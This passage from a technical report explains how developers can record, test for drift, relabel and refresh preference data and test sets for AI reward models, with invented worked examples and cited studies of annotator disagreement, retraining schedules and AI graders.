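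Developers have voluntarily disclosed little about preference data. *Decoding Alignment* found that Google's 2023 and 2024 reports on its early Gemini models didn't give the number of human judgements or explain how Google trained or screened annotators. Google wrote that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data, but didn't make clear whether this included preference data. Google and other developers still don't have to fill these gaps in the newer legal summaries.

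### Privacy and cost

The fields that help most with diagnosis can also identify people. Community Alignment had 3,603 annotators in five countries. Suppose a dataset of that size published each person's country and gender, along with one of six age bands and one of four education levels. With two genders recorded, there would be 240 combinations, averaging about 15 people each. If each person worked in only one month of a year, adding the month would cut the average to 1.25 people. Real groups are uneven, so many annotators would be the only person in theirs.

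The text of the conversations adds to the risk that annotators can be identified. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that annotators had to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details, but a complaint about a particular manager at a small firm may still identify its writer. One annotator completed 249 conversations, and a code that links them all reveals far more about that person than any single conversation does.

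A developer can reduce this risk by publishing only months and broad groups, and keeping exact dates and personal details internally under restricted access. A month is precise enough for most questions about drift, and if each record also has a guideline version, nobody needs the exact day to work out which rules applied. Publishing only totals for each group and batch would reduce the risk further, but outside researchers would then face the ecological fallacy again.

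Annotator codes can even protect privacy in one respect, because they let a company find an annotator's data if the annotator asks the company to delete it.

Most of the fields take almost no effort to record at the time of labelling, because the labelling software already has the date, the model version and the screen layout. At 200 bytes per record, ten fields for a million judgements would take up 200 megabytes. Questions about annotators' backgrounds cost more because they take up paid time, and they also need consent. A team that can record only a few fields should probably start with the label date, the model version, the guideline version and an annotator code, which are the hardest to recover later.

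Companies may also worry less about storing the records than about competitors seeing them. The encyclopaedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* says Elon Musk's company xAI objected that the Californian law would expose its trade secrets. This is a reason to limit what developers publish, but it doesn't justify failing to keep the records or refusing to show them to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

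### Why a complete record can still mislead

Documentation affects what a model learns only if the developer uses it to reweight, correct or remove data. In the first reward model example, the loss for the invented pair would be 0.31 whether the developer had filled in all ten fields or none.

A label's date can't show whether the label is wrong. Its intended use is somewhat more informative, because a label on drafts that users edit clearly wasn't about an agent that sends messages by itself. But someone has to ask people to find out whether they still prefer an apologetic message.

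The review date is the field most likely to be filled in and then ignored. In the invented record, the review was due in February 2025 and nobody carried it out, yet the model trained on that record was still writing messages in December 2026. A developer could enforce the date by setting the training software to leave out any batch whose review is overdue, unless a named person approves its use. For safety data, an overdue review should instead delay the training run, because leaving out an old batch could remove the only examples of a rare danger.

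## When and how to collect preference data again

The batch that contains the apologetic message was due for review in February 2025. If the developer had bought a new dataset that month, nobody would have learned whether the old labels were wrong or why. First checking how many of the old choices people would still make is cheaper and more informative.

### Judging old pairs again

The developer draws a bridge sample at random from the old pairs, has present-day annotators judge them, and counts the choices that differ from the recorded ones. In an invented example, 72 of 400 pairs from 2024 get a different choice in 2026, or 18%. That figure means little by itself, because two annotators often disagree on the same afternoon. The developer therefore also takes 400 pairs that two people judged in the same period, and finds that they disagreed on 48, or 12%. The excess is 6 points, with a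 standard error of

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 400) = 0.025

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 1 to 11 points. Something has probably changed, but it could be a little or a lot.

Ordinary disagreement can be much higher than 12%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten people judged the same pairs twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. A developer who found that 32% of labels had changed after two years might easily blame preference drift if they had no baseline. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted inconsistent repeat ratings in PRISM by likely cause and attributed only one case, about 2%, to a genuine preference that hadn't yet settled. They add that most widely used preference datasets lack repeated items, so developers will usually have to collect the baseline themselves.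 An efficient way is to have two people judge each old pair now.

The same formula applies here as for one person's repeated answers. If the baseline reflects ordinary disagreement in both periods, the expected excess is the average, over all pairs, of

(share who prefer A now − share who preferred A then)²

An excess of 0.06 could mean that opinion moved by about 24 points on every pair, or that it reversed completely on 6% of pairs and did not change on the rest. Sorting the changed pairs by topic helps distinguish these cases. But with 400 pairs spread over ten topics, the margin of error for each topic would be about 16 points, so the developer should sample more pairs from topics where a change seems likely or would do the most harm.

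The direction of the changes is often more informative than their number. If preferences haven't moved, random disagreement should produce as many changes one way as the other. Say that 22 of the changed pairs contrast an apologetic message with a plain one, and that 18 of them moved away from the apology and 4 toward it. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 4 times in 1,000. (This works only if the developer drew the pairs without regard to which answer had won.)

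### Telling new people from new rules

Statisticians who count causes of death faced a similar problem in 1999, when the United States adopted a new revision of the International Classification of Diseases. Their solution was a bridge-coding study, in which they classify a single year's deaths under both the old and new rules (CDC, *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation*). Anderson, Miniño and colleagues did this with a large set of death certificates from 1996 (*Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, 2001).

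The new rules attributed 19% more deaths to septicaemia, a blood infection. Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* therefore multiplies the state's 317 septicaemia deaths in 1998 by 1.19 to get 377 before comparing the count with 1999's. The CDC warns that such ratios may not apply to particular age, race or sex groups. A correction estimated from a whole preference dataset could similarly be wrong for one topic or one group of annotators.

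American school tests show what can happen when a test changes without a bridge between the old and new versions. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how reading scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) in 1986 fell substantially for 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly for 13-year-olds. Officials delayed the results, and Rothman (1990) reported that, according to a new analysis, the fall was mainly due to a change in the test's design. When NAEP modified its tests again in 2004, about 14,000 students in each subject took the old version while more than 20,000 took the new one.

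Preference data needs a slightly larger design, because the annotators may have changed as well as the rules. The developer has two groups judge the same 400 old pairs in 2026. One group worked on the original dataset and the other joined recently. Half of each group, chosen at random, follows the old guidelines, and the other half follows the new ones. Here are some invented results that fit the earlier example:

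| Annotators | Guidelines | Choices that differ from the 2024 label | What has changed since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | 12% | The date |
| New | Old | 13% | The date and the workforce |
| Original | New | 17% | The date and the rules |
| New | New | 18% | All three |

The first row matches ordinary disagreement, so there is no sign of preference drift. The new rules account for about 5 of the 6 extra points and the new workforce for about 1. The developer can compare the two sets of rules within both groups, so all 1,600 judgements help measure the rules' effect, and the margin of error for that effect is about 3.5 points instead of 5.

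If the first row had been 18% instead, the same group would now be choosing differently under the same rules, which is good evidence of drift. If only the last row had risen, the new annotators would probably be interpreting the new rules differently from their experienced colleagues.

In this design, original annotators should judge pairs that a colleague labelled, because people agree with themselves more than with others. Someone who has worked under the new guidelines for a year may be unable to set them aside, and the annotators who are still available may differ from those who left. All four rows use old answers, so detecting policy shift still requires judgements of the current policy's answers.

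*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, shows that refining guidelines can change labels much more in some languages than in others. It relabelled the same items under refined guidelines and compared the results with the original labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the speaker's gender, kappa was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The items came from a subset chosen for disagreement, so the figures probably overstate the change in the whole dataset. Even so, a bridge sample in Japanese alone would not have revealed the low agreement in English and Chinese.

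### Matching the remedy to the cause

New labels are a waste of money if they repeat the old fault, so the remedy should follow from the diagnosis:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Original annotators under the old rules now choose differently | Relabel old answers on the affected topics |
| New rules reverse some choices, as intended | Relabel the pairs that those rules cover |
| Old labels hold, but the reward model fails on current answers | Collect judgements on new answers |
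| The model has a use that no example covers | Write new tasks for that use |
| Annotators interpret the same rule differently | Edit the rule, then test it on a small sample |
| Old labels make predictions of current choices worse | Retire them, or reduce their weight |

If the new annotators cause the difference, relabelling everything could make matters worse. The developer first has to find out whether the old or the new annotators are more like the users.

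Editing a rule is often the remedy that takes the least work. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky and initially disagreed about 31 of the randomly chosen posts. They resolved 21 of these disagreements by discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other ten. If discussion can resolve most of a developer's excess disagreement, a few hours of it may achieve more than thousands of new labels.

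Collecting preference data for uses missing from the dataset costs the most per example, because someone has to design the tasks before anyone can judge the answers. Relabelling existing data cannot add these uses.

### How quickly old data loses value

Whether to retire old data depends on how useful it still is. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measure this by how much current data would train an equally accurate model. They divided Reddit posts from 2006 to 2018 by date, trained a small version of GPT-2 on each period, and tested how well it predicted the next word in posts from the other periods. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text.

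How fast text loses value depends heavily on its subject. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022), which compares Reddit forums, found that text about history loses value very slowly. Neither study measured preference labels, so seven years shouldn't be taken as the half-life of those labels. People's taste in chatbot answers may change while the words they use stay the same, or the other way round.

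Their theoretical result carries over better. Valavi and colleagues prove that even an unlimited amount of outdated data is worth only a limited amount of fresh data. A simple case shows why. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of people now prefer answer A, the true share is about half, and the old labels are off by 5 points. The old labels' squared error is that bias squared plus the usual sampling error, so n old labels are worth m fresh ones when

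0.25 / m = 0.05² + 0.25 / n

| Old labels | Fresh labels that would be equally accurate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 100 |

Here, 100 old labels keep half their value, while 10,000 keep only 1%. Valavi and colleagues therefore argue that a discount should depend on the dataset's size as well as its age. A fixed γ per time step accounts only for age.

Adding old data can make a model less accurate. In principle, giving it less weight is better than deleting it. But the best weights change as the dataset grows, and a developer who tunes them on a small subset will give recent data too little weight. Deletion may therefore be more practical for a large dataset whose old labels are clearly no longer correct. Deleting old safety data is riskier because those examples may be the only ones of their kind.

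A developer could measure the same thing for preference labels by training reward models on increasing numbers of fresh labels until one predicts current choices as accurately as a model trained on the old dataset. This needn't take many labels, since in the example above 100 fresh ones would be as good as any number of old ones.

### Fixed schedules, triggers and rotating panels

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the timing as a trade-off between two costs:

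total cost = α · (number of retrainings) + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining relative to the cost of getting every answer in a period wrong. The trade-off leads to a rule of thumb for a fixed schedule. If each refresh costs c, and the monthly cost of outdated answers starts at zero and grows by h every month, then refreshing every m months costs on average

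c / m + h · m / 2

per month, which is lowest when m = √(2c / h). Take a refresh that costs $500,000 and a model that writes 10 million answers a month. If another 0.5% of answers become unsuitable every month, and each unsuitable answer does 10 cents' worth of harm, h is $5,000 and the best interval is about 14 months. Refreshing twice as often, or half as often, would raise the total cost by only 25%, so a rough guess at the rate of drift is good enough. The formula is a poor fit for safety data, where one bad answer might do enormous harm.

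A fixed schedule is easy to budget for but doesn't account for what has changed since the last refresh. A trigger starts a refresh when a measurement crosses some threshold. Regol and colleagues compared fixed schedules, several automatic triggers that detect shifts in data, and their own method, which forecasts how accurate present and future models will be. Their method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets.

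On electricity price data, when retraining was expensive, someone with perfect foresight would never have retrained. One well-known trigger retrained once on average and had a cost of 3.27, compared with 2.69 for the forecasting method. When retraining was cheap, someone with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times, but the forecasting method retrained only 2.5 times and the trigger once. For electricity prices, and for the flight delays in another of the datasets, the right answer eventually becomes known without annotators, but the right tone for a message to a manager does not, so a developer would have to pay for the measurements the method needs.

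Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a developer tests a bridge sample every month and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 46% chance of at least one in a year without any real change. Testing a second sample before any large purchase would catch most of these. Some triggers, such as a new version of the guidelines, a new policy, a new vendor or a new tool, need no statistics. The developer knows their dates in advance and can plan the labelling around them.

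In a rotating panel, some annotators stay from one round to the next while others are replaced. A panel of 80 people that replaces 20 every quarter keeps 60 from the previous quarter. Changes in those 60 people's ratings can't come from hiring, and comparing them with the 20 newcomers gives some idea of the effect of practice. *HorizonBench* (2026) used a fixed panel to study preferences directly. Participants rated the same 52 preferences in seven surveys and forecast their own later ratings, and they could explain any large forecasting error. A panel costs more because people have to be paid to stay, and those who stay may become less like ordinary users.

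These approaches work well together. At an assumed $5 per judgement, a bridge sample of 400 pairs, each judged by two annotators, costs $4,000, less than 1% of the $500,000 refresh. A developer could afford to collect one every quarter, partly from a panel, and buy a large dataset only after a repeated excess or a known change.

### Relabelling with an AI grader

A language model can relabel old pairs far more cheaply than people can, but its labels reflect its own training date and preferences. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared the safety labels that different language models gave to BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Any two models gave conflicting labels to between 10% and 20% of the samples. Replacing one grader with another could therefore look like a large change in opinion or policy. The developer can check for this with a bridge sample,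 a set of pairs that both graders label.

Graders also become outdated when the answers they judge improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained graders to pick the correct one of two answers, mostly using mathematics problems. Graders trained on answers from older, weaker models did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones in every mathematics experiment. Retraining on the newer answers always helped, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the retrained graders did nearly as well on old answers as before, or better. This suggests using an up-to-date grader even for old pairs. However, the newer models were often larger too, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of age. Mathematics problems also have right answers that don't depend on taste.

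A grader can't be kept up to date with its own labels, so the new information has to come from another source. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) trained an image model on scores from a frozen grader. As the image model changed, the grader's rank correlation with an external panel fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the grader on its own labels restored some agreement each time, but the peak correlation fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

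Giving the grader the current rules helps only if it applies them. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told graders to mark answers against a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on what it had learned in training instead of the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem may be shrinking. The problem was also smaller for facts that change quickly. The experiment tested only facts, but an older grader might also keep applying an outdated idea of politeness.

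Newer graders can also rely too heavily on the information they are given. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked four models whether answers cited internet standards that a later document had replaced. Without any record of replacements, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such citations by comparing the documents. With a record that omitted these replacements, it caught one. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Adding a warning that the record was incomplete recovered most of the missed citations for these three models but also increased false alarms. A developer who gives a grader an incomplete list of guideline changes could therefore get worse results than one who supplies only the old and new guidelines.

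Epidemiologists have long combined cheap, unreliable measurements with a few expensive ones. In a validation study, they apply both to a sample of people and estimate the cheap test's sensitivity (how often it detects a real case) and specificity (how often it correctly clears a healthy person). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction from 1978 to AI graders:

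true share = (grader's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 approves 66% of answers, people would approve (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 60% of them. In one example, about 200 human-labeled answers were enough to narrow the 95% interval to a width of 10 points.

The grader's validation can also go out of date. If the developer had measured a specificity of 0.9 on an older model's answers and reused it here, the formula would have given 70%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger differences on real biology questions. With the same grader, the sum in the denominator, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for guessing, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for another's. Sharing one validation sample between models could lead to a confident but wrong conclusion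 about which model was better.

Even a valid correction fixes only the average. It doesn't identify which labels are wrong, and a reward model learns from individual labels. AI relabelling therefore seems most useful for finding pairs that a clear new rule affects, with people checking a random sample of both the changed and the unchanged labels. For a question of taste, such as whether office workers still like apologetic messages, a grader's label is only a guess at what people would now choose.

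### Refreshing the test as well

A developer who updates the training data but keeps the old test set may reject the better model. If opinion has reversed on a fifth of the test pairs, a model that perfectly follows current preferences scores 80% on the old labels, while one that perfectly follows the old preferences scores 100%.

The stored answers in factual tests already go out of date. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five popular tests. Between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched by July 2025. One test still gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered India would lose a point. GPT-4o mini lost points for up-to-date answers on 17% to 24% of the questions, depending on the test. Some mismatches may be errors in the automated search, which was right about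 90% of the time in a manual check. Age also wasn't the only factor, since the test with the most outdated answers was nearly two years newer than the oldest test.

A test of 1,000 pairs might keep 300 the same and replace the other 700 every year, since replacing the whole test at once would make scores from different years impossible to compare. Each year, the developer runs both the old and the new model on both versions of the test, as NAEP did with its students. Annotators also judge the 300 fixed pairs again, and the developer keeps the old labels next to the new ones so that these pairs can also serve as a bridge sample. The fixed pairs must stay out of the training data, or a high score may only reflect memorization.

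The developer should report the two parts separately, because the fixed part can't cover new uses. A model could keep the same score on drafts from 2024 for years while getting worse at deciding when to send a message by itself.
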